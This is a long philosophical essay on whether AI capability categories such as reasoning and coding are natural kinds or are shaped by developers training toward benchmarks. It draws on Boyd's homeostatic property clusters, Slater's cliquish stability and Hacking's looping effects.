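# Are AI capability categories natural kinds, or are they reshaped by training toward them?

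## What are AI capability categories, and when is a category more than a label?

A capability category is a named group of things that AI models can do, such as reasoning, coding or mathematics. Developers use these categories to announce what a new model is good at, and researchers use them to organise tests. Both uses rest on the assumption that a model that does well at some tasks in a category will do well at the rest. To the extent that this is true, it might be because the tasks draw on something common inside the model, or because developers trained their models toward the category and the tests named after it. Philosophers have worked on the general version of this problem, under the name of natural kinds, since the nineteenth century.

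### Language models, training and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply, a word or part of a word at a time. The network consists of many simple connected units, and what it does depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training by going through an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights when the network gets one wrong.

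The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of the stages in which developers train models. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material over weeks or months, and gains broad knowledge without being specialized for any task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as reading radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives rewards or penalties for them, instead of imitating examples. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, this can be done without a human judge. Developers typically alternate between these later stages and testing until the results meet their specification, so tests are part of development well before anyone publishes a score.

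Many of those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of undergraduate-level examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the score is the percentage that a model answers correctly. That score measures performance on one set of questions. Someone who treats it as a measure of legal knowledge or reasoning in general is using a capability category, and that inference is often unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in tests before release and worse in real use.

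### Where the categories come from

Most of the categories in use came from outside the study of models. Some are labels on test sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts recent progress using the benchmark SWE-bench Verified for "programming", MATH and FrontierMath for "mathematics", and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for "scientific reasoning". It could just as well have labelled GPQA Diamond "scientific knowledge", and the curve would look the same.

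Other categories are jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with those models in September, covers software engineering, mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic search (looking things up over many steps), computer use, real-world professional work, healthcare and several other areas. The list mixes trades, academic subjects and technical features of the software. Someone also had to decide, perhaps sensibly, to put Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, under agentic search and a test named ProgramBench under long context (the handling of very long inputs).

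The most developed of the borrowed categories come from human psychology. To make the vague idea of artificial general intelligence measurable, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper breaks that versatility down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that most major individual intelligence tests now draw on. The theory rests on a century of factor analysis. Psychologists gave many people many tests, looked for scores that rise and fall together from person to person, and inferred an unobserved variable, called a factor, behind each group of such scores. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

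Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from this scheme: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematical ability, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

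The ten domains are adapted from the human list. According to the reconstruction in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch, and built their domains from the rest. The AI version also splits the human list's single ability for long-term storage and retrieval in two. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on storage and 4 out of 10 on retrieval, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. The finer divisions look more like school subjects than parts of a theory of the mind. Mathematical ability is divided into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and the sample questions for general knowledge come under headings such as microeconomics, comparative government and art history.

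*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that the equal weights turn intelligence into a "flat checklist". A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it retained nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They call their weights one choice among many, warn that the total can hide a crippling gap, and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also accept that the domains depend on one another. Advanced mathematics, for instance, needs on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge.

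A more basic problem with using the ten domains to categorize AI capabilities is that the statistics behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describe people, who have brains of roughly one design and childhoods with much in common. Correlations between certain scores in people are weak evidence that the same scores correlate in language models. Hendrycks and colleagues did not need to settle whether they do in order to compare an AI with an educated adult, and could not have settled it with scores for two models.

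Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, also began with psychology, but used its textbooks instead of its test batteries. Their taxonomy has 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. The "Primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The "Constructed" layer contains reasoning, two language domains, emotion and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). The "Integrative" layer contains planning, creativity, moral reasoning and three other domains. Fang and colleagues placed each domain according to how early the ability appears in human development and whether other abilities build on it, giving the second more weight when the two conflicted. They present the domains and the links between them as hypotheses, "not as established properties of LLMs" (large language models).

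They then used the taxonomy to sort 15,934 papers on language models from four large conferences between 2023 and 2025. Reasoning was a direct target of 21.3% of the papers, while six domains, including creativity and moral reasoning, were each targeted by fewer than 2%. Papers on reasoning also dealt with the meaning of language about two and a half times as often as chance would predict. These figures describe what researchers choose to study, and two abilities could often appear in the same papers without being related inside a model.

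The two schemes define reasoning differently. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning and theory of mind in it, whereas Fang and colleagues give each its own domain and place planning a layer higher. Only Hendrycks and colleagues have a domain for mathematics. Neither group has one for coding, the first area listed in Anthropic's summary of its new model's advances.

### Natural kinds and projectibility

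Neither agreement nor disagreement about a category's borders proves whether the category is more than a label. Two experts in cognitive science independently sorted 50 papers with the taxonomy of Fang and colleagues and reached a kappa of 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. So people can apply these labels fairly consistently, but they can also consistently apply a useless label such as "round and green things".

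The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which are all round and green but have little else in common. Finding that the tennis ball bounces is no reason to expect the apple to bounce. The categories "dog" and "water" are more useful because one can study a few samples and rely on the findings for the rest. A natural kind is a category that supports reliable generalisation because its members share more than the feature people use to pick them out.

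Philosophers call a category projectible when one can rely on what one learns from some members for others. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, defines a predicate P as projectible relative to a predicate Q if and only if one can legitimately infer, by induction, from "x is P" to "x is Q". For any piece of beryllium, one can infer from "this is beryllium" that "this melts at 1560 K". From "this has a mass of one kilogram", which was true of both Khalidi's laptop and a pineapple he bought, one can infer only trivialities, such as that it has a mass of less than two kilograms. Because projectibility is relative to Q, a category can be a good guide to one property and no guide to another, so it is always worth asking which property someone hopes to infer.

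Projectibility, or support for induction, is probably not enough to make a category a natural kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), it is necessary but not sufficient. For example, negatively charged things behave predictably, yet few people would call them a kind. Most accounts therefore add some explanation of why the shared properties stay together. In Richard Boyd's account, a causal mechanism keeps them together. Ian Hacking pointed out that the members of some kinds change because of how people classify them.

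Whether AI capability categories are natural kinds is an open question only if "natural" is read broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with a strict sense, in which a natural kind reflects the structure of the world "rather than the interests and actions of human beings". Language models are artefacts whose abilities result from human action, so the strict sense would rule out their capabilities from the start. Khalidi argues for a broader sense, in which the proper opposite of "natural" is "arbitrary". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with marriage. Convention alone makes a man married, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, so people can learn things from the category that its definition does not contain.

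For "coding" to be more than a label, a high score on coding benchmarks has to go with something that did not enter into the score, such as success at programming tasks outside the benchmarks. This rules out defining coding ability as whatever the benchmarks measure. Critics of intelligence testing similarly complain that if intelligence means whatever the IQ test measures, the test cannot fail, and nobody learns anything further from a high score.

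### Kinds of ability and kinds of system

People use "reasoning" both for something models do and for a type of model. Khalidi points out that kinds need not be kinds of object. Plants are a kind of object, but photosynthesis is a kind of process, and there can be kinds of capacity too. Whether reasoning is a kind of capacity is therefore a separate question from whether reasoning models are a kind of software system.

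The system question has a fairly clear answer, at least for 2025. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a reasoning system is one whose developer has trained it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Such systems need more computing power per use, improved most in mathematics, coding and science, and have their own kinds of failure, such as long, repetitive and unproductive chains. Someone who knew only that a model was a reasoning model could have predicted all this with some confidence.

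None of it shows that reasoning is one ability. Writing out the steps might help with several unrelated skills, much as taking notes helps a person with both arithmetic and travel plans. If reasoning is a kind of ability, skill at deduction, say, should help predict skill at induction. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 uneven marks for on-the-spot reasoning: full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. One model's marks cannot settle whether reasoning is a single ability, but they are a reason not to assume that it is.

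The answer to one of the two questions can also change while the other stays open. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, lists reasoning as "always on" in Claude Fable 5, with five levels of effort from low to max. If every leading model comes to work this way, "reasoning model" will no longer distinguish one model from another, but we still won't know whether deduction and planning have a common source.

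### Two explanations and a new test

Past scores cannot easily show why the abilities in a category occur together. Khalidi retells a similar puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Similarly, if a model scores high on every published coding benchmark, its scores fit both "good at coding" and "good at the coding benchmarks that its developer knew about". Only a test that the developer did not know about can distinguish the two descriptions.

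One hypothesis is that the abilities in a category belong together because of an underlying cause in the models that exists independently of the category's name. The rival hypothesis is that developers create the grouping by training models toward the category and the tests labeled with it. On this view, scores on those tests rise together because of that training, and would not have done so if developers had used different categories. Each hypothesis could be right about a different category, or partly right about the same one.

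Suppose someone writes a new coding benchmark and runs twenty models on it before any developer has seen it. If coding has an underlying cause, the models' order on the old coding benchmarks should largely carry over. The old coding scores should also predict the new ones better than scores in history or law do, because almost any test would predict them to some degree. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the capabilities of AI systems correlated strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. Finally, training that improved a model on one sort of programming task should also improve it somewhat on the new ones.

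If developers produce the grouping, the old order should carry over to new tasks only to the extent that they resemble what the developers trained on, for example in format or programming language. Where it doesn't carry over, it should return over the following months as developers learn what the new benchmark contains and train for it.

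## What would make a capability a homeostatic property cluster?

Anyone who claims that an underlying cause holds the abilities in a category together should be able to say what sort of cause would be enough. The usual starting point is Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, which he designed for categories whose members resemble one another loosely but for causal reasons. People who treat reasoning as more than a label believe roughly this about it.

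### Boyd's account

On an older view, the members of a natural kind share an essence, an inner property that explains how they behave. Gold fits this view because every gold atom has 79 protons. But as Slater (2014) notes in *Natural Kindness*, biological species seem to have no essence, yet biologists constantly apply findings about some members of a species to others.

Boyd's 1999 paper *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* describes homeostatic property clusters, in which a family of properties occurs together in many cases although nothing in their definitions requires it. This happens because some of the properties favour the presence of the others, because underlying mechanisms maintain the whole family, or both. Boyd compares this to homeostasis, the process by which a body holds its temperature steady. The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind. A member can lack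 several of the properties, and there can be borderline cases that no further knowledge would settle.

For Boyd, a kind is natural to the extent that people who sort things by it make predictions that come true because the classification fits the causes at work in the world. Slater quotes him describing the subject of the theory as "how schemes of classification contribute to the formulation and identification of projectible hypotheses". Investigators therefore have to discover which properties belong to a kind rather than settle it by agreeing on a definition, as Boyd (1991) had already argued.

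Most red squirrels have russet fur and tufted ears, eat a lot of conifer seeds, and breed with other red squirrels, but one with black fur or a missing tail is still a red squirrel. Boyd lists several causes that keep the properties of a species together. Its members exchange genes with one another and not with other species. They face similar selective pressures, some of their genes work well only in combination, and the way embryos develop limits how far offspring can vary. They also change their surroundings in ways that affect later generations. Because these causes act on nearly all red squirrels, a vet who learns how some squirrels respond to a drug can expect much the same from others.

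Hybrids and ring species are the borderline cases. In a ring species, each population breeds with its neighbours, but the populations at the two ends do not breed with each other. Whether to count them all as one species or two is therefore partly arbitrary.

Biologists also want to explain lasting differences within a species, such as those between peacocks and peahens. Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005), in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, object that a theory about what makes members alike explains these differences poorly. The objection could matter for AI too, since a developer may intend models in the same family to differ, for example by selling a small, fast one and a large, slow one.

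### Mechanism or stability?

Slater thinks that the emphasis on mechanisms is a mistake. A homeostatic mechanism is not enough to make a category reliable, because the mechanism may be unreliable. Slater's guest room has a thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady only while it has power. If the wiring is bad, the temperature will not stay steady, however well the thermostat works when it is on. A robot could switch the thermostat back on, but Slater would then need a reason to trust the robot.

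Slater also denies that a mechanism is necessary. Natural selection sometimes favours the extremes of a species over the middle, which tends to split it in two, yet an ecologist working on a scale of decades can still generalise safely about such a species. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but don't interbreed, so gene exchange cannot explain the resemblance. In Slater's view, a cluster like theirs can last because nothing has disturbed it. Boyd's 1999 paper had already allowed that some clusters hold together without a mechanism, as Onishi and Serpico (2021) point out in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, so the two views are closer than they look.

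Slater asks for "cliquish stability" instead of mechanisms. If five friends form a clique, anyone who spots three of them at the mall can bet that the other two are around, though the whole group may leave at any moment. Properties are cliquishly stable when, for many selections of a few of them, a thing that has those few probably has the rest. This must also remain true under a range of "what if" suppositions, alone and in combination. The suppositions must be consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the investigator's work, and they must not simply contradict the clustering.

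The requirement of relevance makes stability depend partly on purpose. In an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange, anthropologists have believed that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A because the small group that first crossed from Siberia happened to include nobody with the gene for type B. The generalisation might have been false if the weather had been slightly different twelve thousand years ago. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility, because nothing the doctor might do to a patient today would make the generalisation false.

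Someone choosing a model to write code this month is in a similar position. They need a cluster that would hold under ordinary changes, such as a different programming language or a longer file. A forecaster who wants to know what models will be able to do under a new training method needs one that would also hold if developers changed what they train for.

Onishi and Serpico consider Slater's account too thin because some inferences require an idea of the underlying process. An example that Slater takes from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke suggests why. If a roulette wheel has landed on red fifty times in a row, someone who knows the wheel is fair still has no reason to expect red on the next spin. Similarly, if twenty models' scores in deduction and planning rise together, extending that pattern to a new developer's model requires some knowledge of what produced it. Slater accepts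 that people often learn whether a cluster is stable by finding a mechanism. This leaves little for people studying AI to argue about, since they want to know whether a cluster is stable and the mechanism is some of the best evidence for that.

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, raises a further problem by arguing that convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Onishi and Serpico illustrate this with diseases. Different original causes can lead to the same process in the body and hence the same symptoms, and in tertiary syphilis one original cause leads to different processes in different circumstances. Doctors may classify a disease by its original cause if they want to prevent it, or by what is now going wrong in the patient if they want to treat it.

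Animal minds are an example closer to reasoning. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both use tools, and apes and members of the crow family both delay gratification and draw transitive inferences (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C). According to Fettahoğlu (2024), in *Cognition As a Natural Kind*, the last common ancestor of apes and crows lived around 300 million years ago and probably had no such cluster of abilities. Birds also use a different brain region from mammals. A biologist who classifies by ancestry would count these as two kinds of cognition, but Fettahoğlu counts them as one because the category helps predict what an animal will do in untested situations.

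If two models solved the same planning problems by different internal processes, evaluators would have to choose whether to count these as one ability or two. A customer who only wants plans could treat them as the same, but an engineer trying to predict a rare failure would do better to separate them.

Craver doubts that Boyd's theory is free enough of convention to settle disputes about which kinds exist. That would be a serious defect if the goal were a single correct list of capabilities, but it matters less for a particular use. Once evaluators have chosen a purpose and a level of detail, whether the abilities occur together is an empirical question. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, thinks the theory survives the usual objections, at least for diseases, where a mechanism in the body connects symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment.

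### What the cluster would be for reasoning

In Boyd's theory, a kind has members, and the members have properties. The simplest way to apply this to reasoning is to treat individual models as the members and the abilities that people classify as reasoning as the properties. These include deduction, induction, planning and working out what someone else believes. Reasoning is then a cluster if models that have several of these abilities tend to have the rest, and if something causes the abilities to occur together. Each version of a model should count as a separate member, because a developer can change a model a great deal without changing its name.

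A single reasoning score could not be a cluster, because a cluster needs several properties. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, makes this point about general intelligence in people, which geneticists treat as one property that everybody has to some degree, like height. Serpico considers a cluster theory of intelligence as an alternative but doubts that too, and ends by suggesting that psychologists need not treat intelligence as a kind at all. The same could turn out to be true of reasoning in AI models. People could still measure deduction and planning without assuming that they belong to a single kind.

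The list of properties should also include more than the names of tests. Fettahoğlu reports the philosopher Cameron Buckner's cluster account of animal cognition, which lists features of flexible behaviour, including sensitivity to context, fast learning, abstract learning, holding back an impulse, and forming and monitoring expectations. An animal needs many of these features to qualify, but not all. A similar list for reasoning might include solving a problem equally well after it is reworded, or noticing that a conclusion contradicts a premise. If models with high deduction scores also did these things, the category would predict behaviour that the scores don't measure.

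Scale is one of at least five candidates for the homeostatic mechanism. It includes the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. If larger models do better at everything, deduction and planning will improve together, but so will history and translation. Scale could therefore explain why a broad range of abilities cluster together. It would not explain why reasoning forms a separate cluster, or why that cluster contains the abilities people classify as reasoning.

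Shared training data could explain which abilities cluster together. Developers train models on much of the same public text, and a textbook that contains proofs also tends to contain definitions, worked examples and corrections of common mistakes. A model might learn several skills together because they appear in the same texts. If so, developers should be able to change which abilities go together by changing the mixture of texts.

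Shared architecture is a weak candidate for the mechanism behind such a cluster. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a design in which the network repeatedly weighs how much each part of the text matters to the other parts. This design may help explain why models can do certain things at all, or why they share certain weaknesses. But a feature shared by every model can't by itself explain why the models that are better at deduction are also better at planning.

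The abilities might also support one another. A model that gets better at deduction may make fewer mistakes in the middle of a plan, and practice at planning may help it choose which deduction to attempt.

Finally, the cause might be developers' own choices. A company that wants to announce progress in reasoning might collect problems in logic, mathematics and planning and train its model on all of them. When a new version does worse on one sort of problem, staff see the drop in their tests and add training on it until the score recovers. Of the five candidates, this is the most like a thermostat, and like Slater's thermostat, it works only while someone keeps it running. As Onishi and Serpico read Boyd, a homeostatic mechanism can lie inside or outside the system and can have one cause or many, so the theory does not exclude developers. Whether a mechanism that people operate can make a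 category real is a separate question.

### Common cause and mutual support

Boyd's definition covers both properties that favour one another and properties that share a common cause. An investigator has to distinguish the two cases because they lead to different expectations about training.

In the simplest common-cause explanation, a model's deduction score is g + d and its planning score is g + p, where g is something both abilities draw on, d is specific to deduction, and p is specific to planning. The two scores will correlate across models because both include g. If a developer gives one model practice that adds 6 points to d alone, its deduction score rises by 6 and its planning score doesn't change.

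Mutual support can produce the same correlation without any g. Human scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, and psychologists have often explained this by a general factor of intelligence. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that the correlations can arise purely because abilities help one another during development. In their model each ability grows towards a limit of its own and gets a boost from the others. For two abilities with equal support in both directions, growth stops when

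x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

where x is the final level of an ability, K is the level it would have reached alone, and M is the strength of the support. If both K's are 10 and M is 0.2, both abilities end up at 12.5. Now suppose that practice raises K₁ from 10 to 16. The first ability rises to 18.75, and the second rises to 13.75 although nobody practised it.

Suppose K₁ and K₂ vary equally widely from person to person and are uncorrelated. With M at 0.2, the final levels still correlate at 0.38. A psychologist who saw only the scores could describe them well with a general factor. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutual support is the right explanation, the general factor is only an index. It would summarise the abilities as a share index summarises share prices, and looking for it in the genes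 or the brain would be useless. A single factor in the reasoning scores of AI models would be just as ambiguous.

Experiments are more informative, because developers can train a model on one ability and test the rest. If the abilities support one another, training on deduction should improve the abilities that use deduction but not the others. If they share a common cause, training that is specific to deduction should improve nothing else, while training that strengthens the common cause should improve every ability that depends on it, including those that don't use deduction.

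Such an experiment may be harder to interpret than to run. Practice in deduction might teach a model to write out its intermediate steps, and that habit could improve its planning. The habit would be a common cause, even though the result would look like deduction supporting planning. Experimenters could reduce this problem by starting with a model that already writes out its steps. They could also impair one ability and see which others get worse. If the abilities support each other, those that rely on the impaired one should get worse too.

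Support can also run mostly one way, as when arithmetic helps with physics problems more than physics helps with arithmetic. Researchers in other fields already describe kinds as networks of this sort. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (Kendler et al., 2011) discusses a model of mental disorders as networks whose parts reinforce each other. Poor sleep might worsen concentration, which might lead to failures at work, and worry about those failures might make sleep worse.

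If developers' choices cause abilities to cluster, abilities should improve together when developers train for them together, and an ability that developers leave out should fall behind even if it seems closely related to the rest.

### Reynolds on general intelligence

Reynolds applies Boyd's theory directly to AI, but to general intelligence rather than a narrower category such as reasoning. On this account, general intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together when something disturbs them. Reynolds uses the theory to criticise the equal weights and single round of testing in the ten-domain scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. The paper's numbers are all illustrative, and Reynolds did not measure any models.

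The objection to equal weights is that the cluster depends on some abilities, such as retaining new information, more than on others, such as speed. Reynolds therefore proposes to weight each domain i by

wᵢ = λ·gᵢ + (1 − λ)·sᵢ, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9

Here gᵢ is the domain's share of the loadings on the general factor in people, which reflects how closely scores in the domain correlate with general intelligence. Its share of structural importance, sᵢ, reflects how far other abilities depend on it. If gᵢ is 14% and sᵢ is 20%, the domain's weight is 14.6% when λ is 0.9 and 16.4% when λ is 0.6. Reynolds would report the total score across the whole range of λ so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice of λ.

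The sample weights fit poorly with the argument that a lack of long-term storage is very damaging. Reasoning gets 14%, speed 6% and storage 7%, whereas each had 10% under equal weights. A system with full marks everywhere else and zero for storage would therefore score 93 rather than 90. The loadings also come from people, not language models, and are poor evidence of causation. Reynolds treats the weights as a starting point and proposes adding a third term based on experiments in which researchers impair or improve one ability of an AI system and measure the effect on the others. Those experiments would also help distinguish a common cause from mutual support.

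Reynolds also objects to single-session tests. Suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a new session. The first score alone would be misleading. Time does not change a model with fixed weights, so the score probably dropped because the first session contained helpful text or tools that the second lacked. Reynolds proposes three indices, each ranging from 0 to 1, to detect this and other kinds of fragility.

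The profile stability index compares a model's scores in the ten domains before and after a disturbance such as a delay, the removal of tools or a rewording of the questions. For each disturbance, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the old and new profiles. Correlations are compressed near 1, so Reynolds averages them using Fisher's transformation, which stretches that end of the scale. If two disturbances give correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the transformed values are 1.47 and 0.55. Their average is 1.01, which transforms back to 0.77, so the index is (1 + 0.77)/2, or 0.88.

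Reynolds suggests treating 0.85 and above as robust, so this model would pass even though one of the two disturbances rearranged its profile considerably. A profile with no correlation to the original gets 0.5, which Reynolds describes as "halfway to random reorganization" although it is already random. Reynolds calls a system highly brittle if it scores below 0.3, but that requires an average correlation below −0.4, which means that strengths have tended to become weaknesses. The index also doesn't register a uniform fall, so a model that lost half its score in every domain would keep a perfect 1. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to also report the change in average score.

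For the durable learning index, evaluators teach a model new material, test it immediately, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the average ratio of the later scores to the immediate score, capped at 1. It has a similar problem at the low end. If a model could answer half the questions before the lesson and all of them just after, it could forget the whole lesson and still get 0.5. Subtracting the pre-lesson score from both the later and immediate scores would fix this.

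The error-decay index measures how well a model corrects itself over several attempts with a little feedback. It multiplies the proportional fall in the error rate, from the first attempt to the last, by the share of the rate's total movement that was downward. If the error rate over five attempts is 80%, 40%, 60%, 30% and 20%, it has fallen by three quarters overall. It moved by 100 percentage points in total, 80 of them downward, so the index is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

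Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that strength in two cannot fully make up for weakness in the third. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.67. As a test of the whole approach, Reynolds predicts that two systems with equal ordinary scores but clearly different stability should perform differently in real use within six months. If they perform identically, the indices add nothing to the ordinary scores.

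Even with better formulas, Reynolds's profile index would not establish that abilities form a cluster. A model that is excellent at deduction and very poor at planning gets a perfect score as long as it stays that way. Slater distinguishes between a thing keeping its properties and properties reliably occurring together, and argues that a natural kind requires only the second. The profile index measures something closer to the first. To find out whether skill at deduction goes with skill at planning, an evaluator would have to compare many models.

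### Developers as background

Reynolds looks at one model at a time because someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know what that model can sustain on its own, and facts about models in general could obscure this. Reynolds recognises that schooling, upbringing and culture also help to keep human abilities together, but treats such population-level causes as background. Reynolds names context windows (the text a model can take into account at one time), retrieval databases and tools as their AI counterparts. Training would be a closer counterpart to schooling, and developers decide what it contains.

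The paper discusses developers as people who might game the tests. Reynolds proposes announcing the types of disturbance in advance but choosing the particular ones by lottery, so that a company cannot train for the exact test. This is a sensible precaution against inflated scores, but it does not show why a model has its abilities.

Much of Boyd's explanation of species depends on the population. Animals exchange genes with one another, which a biologist could not discover by examining a single red squirrel. Examining a single AI model may leave out just as much. Two models could do equally well in deduction and planning, and have profiles that stay the same after every delay and rewording. In one, both abilities depend on the same internal process. In the other, they are unrelated, and its developer trained it on each because both counted as reasoning. Reynolds's indices could be identical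 for the two models. But if both developers stopped training planning and went on improving deduction, later versions of the first model should also get better at planning, at least to the extent that the new training strengthens the shared process. In later versions of the second, planning should fall behind deduction.

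## What is a looping effect, and can a language model be part of one?

If a developer trains a model on planning because planning counts as reasoning, the category has helped create what it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how this happens with people. A diagnosis can change how patients behave, and psychiatrists may then have to change the diagnosis to fit them. Hacking's account may not extend to language models, because philosophers disagree about whether the members of a category have to know how people classify them for it to apply.

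### Making up people

Hacking used two slogans in his British Academy lecture *Kinds of People* (2006). "Making up people" refers to how a new classification can create a new way of being a person. The "looping effect" refers to how investigators change the people they study, making them what Hacking called "moving targets" that the old description no longer quite fits.

The clearest example is multiple personality. A few sensational cases appeared around 1970, similar to some that doctors had described a century earlier and largely forgotten, and a few psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. More and more unhappy people then developed the symptoms. At first they had the two or three personalities that psychiatrists expected, but within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became part of the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more of them. Psychiatrists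 also decided that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood that the patient had repressed, and patients then recovered memories that fit this explanation.

Popular stories played a part too. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) retells Hacking's account of two famous patients. Eve had three personalities, and after a film about her came out, most new patients also had three. Sybil had sixteen, and after a book and a film about her, the average rose to sixteen. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be bars for people with multiple personalities, as there were for gay people, but he visited one in 1991. Psychiatrists have since renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several distinct personalities, and patients no longer have them.

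Hacking thought a name could not have done all this by itself. His lecture lists five interacting elements: the classification, the people, institutions, knowledge and experts. The institutions included clinics, annual conferences, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. "Knowledge" covers whatever the experts taught and the public believed, true or not, such as the claim that 5% of the population had the disorder. The experts disagreed with one another. When a patient told one sceptical doctor in Ontario that she had multiple personalities, the doctor asked for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph on it, and said that this was the person under treatment. Hacking thought a patient convinced by such a doctor would probably become a very different person from one whose therapist believed in the diagnosis.

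Hacking used "making up people" to mean only that a new way to be a person came into existence. In 1955 nobody lived as a multiple personality, or dealt with family, friends and employers as one, and by 1985 people did. Someone who believes in the diagnosis can accept this while holding that many people had multiple personalities in 1955 and nobody had noticed, and so can a sceptic who thinks that nobody really had them even in 1985. Hacking drew the same distinction for autism. He thought it plainly false that there were no autistic children before a psychiatrist described them in 1943, but true that high-functioning autism became a way to be a person only some time after that.

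Hacking had earlier called categories like these "interactive kinds" and contrasted them with "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which are the same whatever physicists call them. By 2006 he had given up the idea of an interactive kind, because he thought there was no clear class of such kinds and no clear class of natural kinds either. He kept the idea of the looping effect. Other philosophers still use the older term, which does little harm if it means only that classification changes the members of a kind.

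### Does a loop require awareness?

The anthropologist Mary Douglas objected early on that microbes also change because of how people classify them. Doctors label a microbe harmful and attack it, the microbe mutates, and the doctors have to revise their classification. Hacking replied that microbes change without being aware of what people are doing to them.

This reply relies on the following argument. In a looping effect of the relevant sort, the members of a category respond to the classification itself, not just to what people do as a result of it. Responding to a classification requires some awareness of it, or at least of being treated in a certain way. People have this awareness and microbes do not, so looping of this sort happens only to people.

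Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, disputes the premise that members of a category respond to the classification itself. Hacking wrote of tuberculosis that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi points out that words alone do very little to people either. If a psychiatrist had invented multiple personality but never shared or used the idea, no patient would have changed. Psychiatrists had to spread the idea, diagnose people and treat them differently. So in Hacking's cases, as with the vaccine, the effect comes from what people do with the classification.

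The premise about awareness does not fit all of Hacking's own cases. Patients could take on new personalities in therapy without knowing the theory behind the diagnosis. Hacking also wrote that refugee women who speak no English can acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because of how others classify them. Autistic children were another difficulty, since many have severe problems with communication. *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (Tsou, 2025) quotes Hacking's answer that interaction includes the consequences for the whole class of people and for others close to them. If a classification can affect a child through the behavior of parents and teachers, it is hard to see why one can't affect a cow through the behavior of a farmer.

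Khalidi's main example is the dog. Some 15,000 years ago, people began to treat some wolves as tamer than others. They kept and bred the tame ones, and over many generations this produced a new sort of animal. People then needed new categories for it, from "dog" to "golden retriever". Dogs don't notice selective breeding, though they may notice being trained. The loop can start without the animal's awareness, as long as someone, such as the breeder, is aware of the difference between tame and wild.

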